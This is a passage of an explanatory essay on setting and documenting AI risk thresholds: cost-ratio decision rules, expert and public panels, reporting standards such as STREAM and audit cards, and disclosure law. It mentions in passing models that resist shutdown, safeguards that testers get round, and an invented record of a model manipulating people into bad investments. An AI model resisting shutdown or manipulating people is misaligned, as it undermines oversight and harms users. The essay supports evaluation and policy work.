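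Carl Hempel, another philosopher of science, later named this problem *inductive risk*, the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a model is dangerous, wrongly accepting it is a false alarm and wrongly rejecting it is a miss. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), points out that moving the cut-off on a given test only trades one kind of error for the other. Reducing both takes a better test, which costs money. In the 1990s a two-year cancer study on 200 rats cost roughly $3 million, and with 50 rats at each dose it still could not detect a 1% rise in cancer. Similarly, if an AI model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a tester who runs it 50 times has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

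### The cost-ratio rule

Decision theory turns the trade-off into a formula. Suppose a regulator can restrict a model or allow it, and thinks that the model would cause serious harm with probability p. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which is what people lose if the regulator restricts a harmless model. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to allow a dangerous model than to restrict it. Restricting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and allowing has an expected cost of pM. The regulator should restrict when

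pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

Doctors have used this rule since the 1970s, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. *The threshold model revisited* gives the derivation. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

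Only the ratio of M to F matters, so people can use the rule without putting a price on either.

| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Restrict above | Decision if the probability of serious harm is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Allow |
| 9 | 10% | Allow |
| 19 | 5% | Either |
| 99 | 1% | Restrict |
| 999 | 0.1% | Restrict |

Two people can therefore agree that the probability is 5% and still disagree about releasing the model, because one thinks a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is 99 times as bad. More testing would end their disagreement only if it moved their estimate below 1% or above 10%.

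The ratio also determines whether a test is worth running. A poor test that moves the estimated probability from 10% to either 12% or 8% would change the decision only for someone whose ratio is between roughly 7 and 11. Anyone with a ratio of 99 would restrict the model whatever the result.

Different precautions need different thresholds because they do different amounts of harm when they prove unnecessary. Suppose that failing to take a needed precaution does 1,000 units of harm. A content filter that does 10 units of harm if unnecessary is worth adding when the probability that it is needed is above about 1%, while a halt to development that does 250 is worth it only above 20%. These figures assume that both precautions prevent all of the harm. If the filter stopped only half of it, its threshold would roughly double.

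The formula also shows why it matters who decides. Suppose society's ratio is 99, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the cost of a miss, through lawsuits and lost business. If it considers only its own costs, its ratio is 9.9 and its threshold is about 9% instead of 1%, even if its estimates of the danger are honest. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) goes further and accuses AI laboratories and safety organisations of taking over life-or-death decisions about risk and subverting democratic processes.

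If M is infinite, as some people might say of human extinction, the rule's threshold falls to zero and any risk at all justifies any restriction. The rule also needs a probability. Without one, a regulator could use the minimax rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. The regulator would then restrict the model whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm, however unlikely the harm. Others reject the weighing altogether because they believe nobody may expose strangers to a risk of death for other people's benefit. They would want a fixed cap on the risk, but testers can't set it for them because that is also a value judgement.

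### Could scientists just report the probability?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should state how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor inoculating children needs more confidence in the batch than a vet inoculating pet monkeys, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects it can't serve both. If the scientist instead gives the probability that the batch is safe, the doctor and the vet can each decide based on how bad a mistake would be.

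Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so still makes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he admitted that his view had serious difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability.

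Douglas's more practical answer is that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists re-examined the rat liver slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and again at the request of the paper industry in 1990, and the three evaluations found different numbers of tumours. In 1990 the seven pathologists settled the slides they disagreed on by majority vote, and the state of Maine relaxed its regulation after the new count. Dioxin looks safer if pathologists count every borderline slide as healthy, and more dangerous if they count them all as cancer. Anyone who later calculates a probability from the count inherits that choice, usually without knowing it.

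People who score AI tests make similar choices. They have to decide, for example, whether a model fails if it gives half of a dangerous recipe, or if it resists shutdown only after an odd prompt. A company that publishes only the final failure rate makes these decisions for its readers.

Philosophers still disagree about how much of Jeffrey's position survives. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas and others have failed to refute it. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes the middle position that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where the choice of method adds little uncertainty and nobody is likely to manipulate or misunderstand the reported probabilities. AI risk testing seems to meet neither condition, because different tests of the same property often give conflicting results and the company reporting the result usually wants to sell the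 model.

Jeffrey's advice is still sound for the final step. A tester who reports "a 3 to 8% chance of serious harm, counting half-recipes as failures" gives a regulator much more information than one who reports "safe".

### How examiners set a pass mark

Educational testers have had to set thresholds openly for decades, because people who fail an exam complain and sometimes sue. Their best-known procedure takes its name from William Angoff, who described it in 1971. The organisers gather a panel of people who know the subject, and the panel writes a description of a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates, for every question, the probability that such a candidate would answer it correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects from the borderline candidate, and the average over all the judges is the proposed pass mark.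 For a made-up test of four questions:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Expected score | 2.40 | 2.50 | 2.30 | 2.40 |

The pass mark would be 2.4 out of 4, or 60%. In most modern versions the judges then see how real candidates did on each question and how many would fail at the proposed mark. They discuss the differences and estimate again. An examining board sets the final mark and may raise or lower it slightly, depending on whether it is more worried about passing incompetent candidates or failing competent ones. This adjustment applies the cost-ratio rule informally. The American professional standards for testing call for testers to document clearly how they arrived at the mark and why.

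In 1993 a panel of the US National Academy of Education studied how the government had used a version of this procedure to set achievement levels for its national school tests, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The panel doubted that judges could make the estimates the procedure required. Other measurement specialists defended the method, and the levels kept their official trial status for decades. An open procedure therefore doesn't make a threshold valid, but this one let outsiders examine how the judges had worked and argue about it with evidence, which they can't do with most AI companies' cut-offs.

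An AI version might gather virologists and biosecurity specialists to describe the least capable model that would give real help to someone with basic training. The panel would then estimate how often such a model would pass each item on a test. These estimates would be less reliable than a teacher's, because teachers have taught hundreds of borderline pupils and nobody has knowingly examined a borderline dangerous model. A model may also solve the hardest items and fail easy ones, so the panel may not be able to picture a typical borderline case. The feedback stage would also have little data to use, because few trials have tested what people can do with a model's help.

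The record-keeping would transfer much more easily. A company could name its panel, publish the description of the borderline model, collect each judge's estimate before any discussion and report how far apart the estimates were. When Anthropic used a 2.8-fold improvement in weapons planning as a cut-off, readers couldn't tell whether its specialists had all proposed figures close to 2.8 or figures ranging from 1.5 to 5, which a record like this would have shown.

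Specialists on an Angoff panel, such as virologists, can judge how much a given ability would help an attacker. But they have no special claim to decide how to weigh a missed danger against a false alarm, because the people who would suffer the attack or lose a useful tool have at least as good a claim to judge how bad each mistake would be.

### Designing a measure with the people it affects

A cost ratio also assumes that people agree on what counts as harm. In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian discuss *thick concepts*, which both describe and evaluate. Their example is well-being, but "safety" fits too, since calling a model safe describes its behaviour and also approves of it. They think that in research far from policy, it can be acceptable for researchers to use such a word as a technical term, without its evaluative part, or to rely on their own values. But when a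 measure may change people's lives, they argue, researchers should settle its meaning through a legitimate political process that includes those people.

They tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial trouble and wanted to measure whether its clients were "thriving". A survey of the charity's users drew 1,550 responses. A working group with equal numbers of people with experience of financial insecurity, charity staff and academics then carried out 23 interviews and agreed on a definition. Twelve more people with experience of financial insecurity reviewed it. The project paid these participants the London living wage and credited them as co-authors.

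Turn2us had already found that existing academic questionnaires didn't suit its work. Some were too long for people desperate for help, and others barely detected the changes that Turn2us's help made. The group produced a definition and some possible questions, but at the time of writing had no fully validated scale. Alexandrova and Fabian have therefore shown that a mixed group can agree on a construct, but not yet that it can turn one into a good instrument.

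Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, argues that some measures work only if they fit stable relationships in nature, which don't change to suit anyone's values. His example is the Rossi-Forel scale, an early measure of earthquakes that ranked them on ten levels by effects such as "general panic". Nobody could say whether the step from level III to V was as large as the step from VI to VIII. Seismologists found a scale with meaningful distances only by leaving concerns such as panic out of its design.

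This is a good reason not to let a public vote override the evidence about whether an instrument works, but a weaker reason to exclude the public from setting the definition. Seismologists publish intensity maps alongside magnitudes because emergency planners need to know how badly the ground shook where people live. A threshold also requires less than a full scale does. It needs a test that reliably separates cases above the line from cases below it, but it doesn't need equal distances between scores.

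Technical specialists can also overrule people too easily. Alexandrova and Fabian note that patients often help to draft health questionnaires, only for statisticians to drop an item the patients consider crucial because it lacks the right statistical properties. Advocates had a similar experience when they asked why audits under New York City's law on hiring software didn't cover disability. They were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure, according to Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who spoke at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025).

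### What happened when someone asked the public

Governments, companies and charities have run several exercises in which ordinary people discussed AI at some length.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they discussed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' juries, UK, 2019 | 36 people in two juries, for five days each | Whether accuracy or explanation matters more in an AI system | The data-protection regulator drew on the verdicts in its guidance |
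| Collective Constitutional AI, US, 2023 | About 1,000 adults | Rules for a chatbot's behaviour | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules and later gave Claude one principle from them |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should treat their users | Meta received the results but had not bound itself to follow them |
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | 11 people | What governments should do about AI | No clear effect on policy |
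| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people | AI policy in the EU | Officials received a report after negotiators had agreed the AI Act |
| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | About 450 people | Online deception, including faked advertisements | A fraud law passed that July made large platforms verify their advertisers |

In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting rules overlapped by about half with those Anthropic's staff had written. In March 2024, Anthropic adopted one principle from the public's rules for Claude, encouraging respect for disability rights. This was a real but small change, and the company decided which of the public's ideas to adopt.

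Taiwan's citizens' assembly has the best claim to having changed the law. The digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose a group of volunteers that matched the makeup of the population. They met online in small groups and strongly supported making platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements. The government wanted to act on fraud before the assembly met, so the assembly probably strengthened a policy that was already coming.

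The British juries came closest to deciding how much worse one kind of mistake is than another, because they judged which mistakes matter more in which setting. After hearing from expert witnesses, the jurors generally preferred the more accurate system for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, even if nobody could explain its decisions, but they put more weight on explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. The jurors were ordinary people, and they made these judgements within a week.

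None of the six exercises set a threshold for a dangerous ability. Surveys have come closer by asking people how much risk they would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Under the cost-ratio rule, this implies that they consider a catastrophe at least 99 times as bad as losing those benefits. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, which implies that they consider a catastrophe at least 22 times as bad as the delay.

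Other answers in the same survey suggest caution about taking such numbers literally. 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times higher, yet only half of the sample firmly refused it. The questions differ in important ways, since one concerns a single flight and the other a worldwide catastrophe with great benefits attached. Still, most respondents who chose aviation probably meant "very safe" rather than a particular probability. A majority also supported a delay of 50 years. They may care that much about catastrophe, or they may have overlooked the difference between 10 and 50 years. A survey meant to measure acceptable risk needs validation like any other instrument, for instance by asking for the same ratio in two ways and comparing the answers.

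Simpler polls show which broad approach people prefer, but not how strict they think the standards should be. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters in the US. For the most advanced systems, 78% chose mandatory standards over no regulation, and 66% chose them over a ban on more powerful AI.

Companies and governments have promised to consult more widely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and that 27 countries and the EU announced they would define thresholds before the next summit. Both pledges stressed input from a range of trusted actors. The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, ended without any agreed thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers'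 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's policy 0% for consultation because it found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable.

Raman and colleagues consulted people about their recommendations and revised them as a result. Their first draft, in November 2024, treated only malicious uses of a model's abilities as potentially intolerable. After an online workshop that December and comments by email, they added broader harms, such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. They consulted experts, from universities, companies, campaign groups and governments, but the changes still show that the list of risks depends partly on who gets to comment.

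### The case against participation

Organisations can use consultation to gain approval without giving up any power. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They observed that companies already rely heavily on participants, such as unpaid users who label images, without giving them any say. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University told the National Academies workshop that frontline workers and community members rarely have the power to shape the measures, even when they take part in AI projects. *The thick and thin of public involvement* (Tennison, 2025) distinguishes "thin" involvement, which collects people's first reactions, from "thick" involvement, which asks them to think hard about a problem. By that standard, most of the numbers on acceptable AI risk come from thin involvement.

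The remedy is to decide before the exercise starts who will receive the panel's answer and what they must do with it. An agency could commit either to adopt the panel's cost ratio or to publish its reasons for departing from it. Without such a commitment, a company can praise the panels that agree with it and ignore the rest.

Technical difficulty is a stronger objection to asking the public some questions than others. Few people could say whether a test of virology has enough items, and a week of briefings wouldn't change that. But biologists can't say any better than other citizens whether it is worse to delay a medical tool by a year or to run a 1% risk of an epidemic. Experts and the public both find very small probabilities hard to think about. Organisers can help by using frequencies ("one in a thousand") and by giving participants time to revise their answers after seeing what those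 answers imply.

A panel can choose a cost ratio without seeing a weapons test's questions or the model's answers, which might help an attacker if outsiders could read them. Britain dealt with a similar problem over nuclear power. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the inquiry's inspector recommended that the safety regulator publish what risk it considered tolerable so that people could debate it. The regulator did so in 1988 and revised the document in 1992 after receiving comments. It gave 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk that any member of the public should have to bear from a large industrial plant, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Publishing these figures didn't require revealing how to sabotage a reactor. The public still had to trust specialists to calculate whether each reactor met the limits, and an AI panel would have to trust whoever saw the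 secret results.

Some of the people with most at stake can't attend. A pandemic that began with help from an American model would spread to other countries, and Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population. A panel of Americans who counted only American deaths would leave out most of the harm from a miss, and might also overlook people abroad who would benefit from the model. Organisers can recruit internationally, as Meta did in four countries, or appoint someone to speak for absent groups, as Wales has done with its commissioner for future generations. Neither gives the absent people a vote, but a panel can at least say whose losses it counted, so that others can object.

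### How the work could be divided

These objections are much stronger against public involvement in building a test than in deciding what the test is for. It makes sense for the public to decide what counts as serious harm and how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and for specialists to build the test and estimate the probabilities.

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz describe part of the handover, which they call context specification. In their invented example, a railway company is considering buying software to screen job applicants. Its staff ask whether the tool will shift liability onto frontline workers, and the team turns this question into a construct, accountability, with signs that evaluators could look for. The result is a written brief on what to measure and why, and the evaluators choose the final metrics. The method isn't limited to hiring software, but it has no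 step for choosing a cost ratio.

A panel is unlikely to agree on a single ratio, and the threshold it ends up with depends heavily on how the members' answers are combined. Suppose five members say that a miss is 4, 9, 19, 99 and 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Their thresholds would be 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1%. The average of the thresholds is about 7%, but the average of the ratios is 226, which gives a threshold of 0.4%. One member's extreme answer accounts for most of the difference. The median gives a threshold of 5% whether the organisers use the ratios or the thresholds. It would also beat any other threshold in a majority vote if each member prefers thresholds closer to their own. A panel could reasonably give more weight to its most worried members, but it should choose the method before anyone knows the answers.

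Specialists would then look for the test score at which the probability of serious harm reaches 5%. This step is the weakest part of the scheme, because nobody can yet estimate that probability well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and rely on them more if estimates improve. It also warns that a risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. A publicly chosen ratio would leave that incentive in place, but it would stop a company from quietly changing its view of how bad a miss would be after seeing the results. Anyone who wanted a different decision would have to argue about the probability or ask the public to reconsider the ratio.

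A panel of 60 citizens or a panel of virologists has no authority to bind a country, so a legislature or an agency answerable to one would have to adopt the ratio, as an examining board adopts a pass mark. Elected politicians could reject a panel's figure, but they would then have to defend a different one in public.

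## What must be written down so that outsiders can check a risk measurement?

Outsiders cannot check a company's claim if it says only that its model is "below the threshold." To find out whether the claim is wrong, they need to know how the company defined the risk and why its test is relevant to that risk. They also need a sample of the test, an account of how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability, the scores of people who did the same task, and the margin of error. To judge the decision based on the result, they need the cut-off and the reasons for it, any disagreement over the result, who paid for the work, and when the result expires.

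### An invented example

Harmful manipulation is one of the risks that the EU's Code of Practice tells developers of the most advanced models to assess. In the record below, a developer concludes that its model is under its threshold for this risk. **The developer, the trial and all the numbers are invented.**

| Field | Invented entry | Error that could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Getting people to act against their own interests through lies, false urgency or hidden motives | The score counts everyone who invested, including people the model persuaded honestly. |
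| Why the test bears on the risk | Fraudsters could use the model to sell bad investments in thousands of chats at once | The cut-off compares one chat with one chat and ignores scale. |
| Test and sample | 600 adults receive £20 each. A third chat with the model, a third chat with a human seller and a third read a leaflet. The score is the share who invest. In a sample chat, the model offers to double the money by Friday. | The offer is too obviously a fraud to resemble a good one. |
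| Effort to draw out the ability | Two days' work on prompts, with safeguards on. The model refused in 60 of 200 chats, and 6 of those 60 people invested anyway. | Refusals lowered the score, and a fraudster might get round them. |
| Human baseline | 12 of a sales firm's best staff, paid for each success, persuaded 44 of 200 people (22%) | Readers would assume that the model was competing with ordinary people. |
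| Result and uncertainty | The model persuaded 50 of 200 (25%), 3 points more than the sellers (95% interval: −5 to 11) | The model would seem to be well under the cut-off. |
| Cut-off and reasons | 10 points above the sellers, fixed before the trial. Staff thought a smaller gain would add little to fraud. | The company could have picked the figure after seeing the result. |
| Dissent | One of five reviewers objected that real fraudsters build trust over weeks | A 20-minute chat can't detect slow manipulation. |
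| Who paid | The developer chose and paid the firm that ran the trial | The firm had a reason to please its client. |
| When the result lapses | After six months, or when the model gains a voice or a memory of past chats | Someone could cite the result for a more persuasive version. |

With this record, an outsider could reject the developer's conclusion using arithmetic alone. The interval extends to 11 points, so the trial can't rule out a gap larger than the cut-off. If the rates stayed the same, the trial would have needed about 280 people in each group, instead of 200, to bring the top of the interval below 10. Refusals also matter, because 44 of the 140 people the model did try to manipulate invested, or 31%, which is about 9 points higher than the human sellers' rate. The trial doesn't support the claim that the model is "below the threshold", though neither calculation shows that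 the model is dangerous.

### The STREAM standard

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets to describe training data, and in 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards to describe models. Current practice grew out of these proposals. Developers now commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in a model card or system card, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They decide for themselves how much detail to give.

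McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what such a document should contain when it reports benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. They based their draft on shortcomings they had seen in earlier reports, then revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and campaign groups. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how the testers built and marked the test, how they drew out the model's abilities, the model's scores, the baseline, and the interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated markers, so usually no more than 23 apply to one test.

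Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and further requirements for a full point. For a human baseline, a model report meets the minimum by stating the number of participants and their qualifications. A full point also requires it to explain how the testers recruited them. All the information must be in the model report itself, because readers should not have to piece the evidence together. A company gets no credit for a baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

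The most demanding criteria concern interpretation. A company must describe the results that would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered them in advance, either publicly or with a credible outsider. It must also report notable disagreements and how long its safety team had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues give sample text for each criterion. In one sample, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting ability, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. For the same reason, a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the ability.

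STREAM has no criterion covering who paid for a test or when its result expires. Its closest equivalent to an expiry date is a forecast of how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months.

### What published documents leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, and the companies had published them before STREAM existed. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, eight of them fully. The reports met far fewer criteria when each test was scored separately. OpenAI's at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any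 test, and Google's at most 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They included no example questions, no full account of how the testers drew out the models' abilities, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

Reed and colleagues describe a case that shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question. Both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, required models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably hidden the difference. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have disclosed that its method differed, but it could have discussed what the easier format might hide.

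Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and might have equalled them on the other three. Reed and colleagues acknowledge in a note under their chart, however, that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. The comparison on that test therefore favours the model.

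All three researchers also helped to write STREAM, and they had to use judgement to apply it. They recorded their reasons and invited the companies to object before settling the grades. Their overall impression was that reports were becoming more detailed, so the 2025 figures may not describe current reports.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) covers much of what STREAM omits. An audit card is a checklist for the circumstances of an evaluation: who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators should also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout.

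To see how often evaluators already disclose these things, Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports by developers and outside organisations from 2023 to 2025. Grades ranged from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 2 (comprehensive disclosure).

| What the report should cover | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
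| How they were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only three reports gave any information on selection, payment or conflicts of interest, and they mostly described people hired for human baselines rather than the evaluators. Seven described the evaluators' access or resources. None listed conditions that would make its findings obsolete, such as further training of the model. The grades are coarse, but the gaps are so large that this matters little. Official guidance had similar gaps. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, eight called for disclosure of how evaluators were chosen and paid, and two called for disclosure of their access.

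Guidance has since improved on one of these points. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote for the website of Canada's industry ministry in July 2026, lists potential conflicts of interest among the minimum disclosures.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer or how much randomness the testers allowed. Both a developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For those pairs, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

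For the median benchmark, the database held three of the 28 documentation fields that Reuel and colleagues looked for, or 10.7%. This figure overstates how much documentation is missing, because many of the fields come from automatically generated descriptions, and the database had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore had no description in the database, whatever its designers had published. Nobody could have filled in some of the other fields, because the project had only just created them.

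Outsiders can sometimes catch errors by comparing results, but only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some differences could be due to chance, since the 5% cut-off does not account for sampling error. Most of the results come from ordinary capability tests, so they are weak evidence about how well companies document tests for weapons or loss of control.

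### What the law requires

The European rules require more detail, but mainly for the regulator. A developer that follows the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) must write a *model report* for each model it covers. In the report, the developer must justify accepting the remaining risk, describe its safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how testers ran and scored each evaluation, how they drew out the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with a human baseline. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five samples of inputs and outputs, chosen at random so that the developer can't pick only harmless ones.

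This covers most of what a checker needs, but the full report goes to the EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary at most, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

California's SB 53 requires more public documents but less detail in them. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model, describing the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) adds that developers must send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. None of these duties specifically requires sample questions, human baselines or margins of error.

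*California SB 53* (2025) allows developers to redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely unless the law requires detail, because a precise claim carries more legal risk than a vague one.

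Legislators knew that documents alone would not make models safe. The law's findings say that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". That is true, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a developer had taken due care without the documents.

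### Secrecy and its remedies

Some of the information needed to check a risk measurement is dangerous to publish. The answer key to a test of a model's weapons knowledge may explain how to make a weapon, and an account of how testers got round a model's safeguards helps anyone who wants to do the same.

The usual remedy is to give different readers different amounts of detail. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposes three tiers for biological tests. The public would see the research question, the general method, the main findings, the limitations and an example question, redacted if necessary. Trusted experts and government agencies would also see the full threat scenario and detailed methods. Only those who need the information to reduce the risk would see a model's specific weaknesses and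 private test sets.

STREAM asks companies to publish how testers drew out a model's abilities unless the information is sensitive, while the Forum's tiers would keep the details among trusted experts. The Forum acknowledges that many specialists disagree, and suggests that companies could publish the number of hours spent on this work. That would be a useful minimum, because a low score after six weeks' work is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than the same score after two days' work.

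Some experts told the Frontier Model Forum that companies should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. Such a claim needs close checking, and an account of how a model failed is less useful to an attacker than one of how it succeeded. This is a good argument for publishing methods and results, but not answer keys, which are dangerous whether or not the model knew the answers. However, if companies publish full details of reassuring results and only the overall finding for alarming ones, outside scientists will lack details of the most important tests.

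When a detail must stay secret, STREAM gives credit if a company shows it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about it. The statement's value depends on what the body saw. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes levels of information for outside evaluators. For a company's internal tests, the lowest level is the company's own assertions about them, and the highest includes full reports and transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave. A statement based only on the company's assertions adds little, so the body should disclose in its statement which level of information it had.

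Publishing a test's questions can also ruin the test, even if they don't help attackers, because they may end up in the training data of later models. ISED recommends that evaluators hold some questions back and compare scores on the published and hidden sets. If a model gets 85% on several hundred published questions and 70% on equally hard hidden ones, it has probably learned some of the published ones. Developers can generate new training material from published questions, so evaluators may need to keep a large share of the test hidden.

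If evaluators put hidden questions to a model running on its developer's computers, the developer may be able to record every question. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need to protect their tests just as developers need to protect their models, and finds that current methods don't protect evaluators enough.

A company can also seal a test or cut-off before it sees any results by publishing a *hash*, a short code that a program computes from a file. Outsiders can't recover the file from the code if the contents are too long or random to guess. Changing even one character of the file gives a different code, so an auditor who later receives the file can recompute the code and check that the company has not altered it. This works only if the company seals a single version. Otherwise it could seal several cut-offs and reveal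 the one that suits it.

### Complete records of bad decisions

Long documents can meet a rule and still inform very few people. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that auditors use evaluation reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers lack the time and technical background to read them closely. Reuel and colleagues therefore offer two views of each record: a default view with a few plain sentences on what a test measures and its main weakness, and another with the technical settings. A summary like this is useful if it links to the evidence behind each sentence, because otherwise readers have to trust whoever wrote it.

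McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty compliance by asking specific questions. A company can answer "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with generalities, but not a question about whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Staufer and colleagues warn that the time spent writing detailed answers could come at the expense of the evaluation itself, especially in small organisations. It therefore makes sense to require the fullest records for the most consequential results.

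A specific and honest report can still describe poor testing choices. Under STREAM, a company that never checked its automated marker against human experts can get full credit for that criterion if it briefly explains why. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report on a badly flawed test can comply with the standard, because the standard covers only reporting. Treating the total points as a safety score would therefore be a mistake.

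The invented manipulation record has the same limitation. All ten fields are complete, and the developer chose the cut-off before the trial and explained why. The cut-off is still too lenient, because a model that only matched the best human sellers would pass, even though a fraudster could run thousands of copies at once.

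## What makes an outside review independent, and do companies act on it?

A complete record, like the one for the invented manipulation trial, lets an outsider spot a lenient cut-off. To act on that, the outsider would also need to see more than the company chose to write down, be free to publish the objection, and get an answer.

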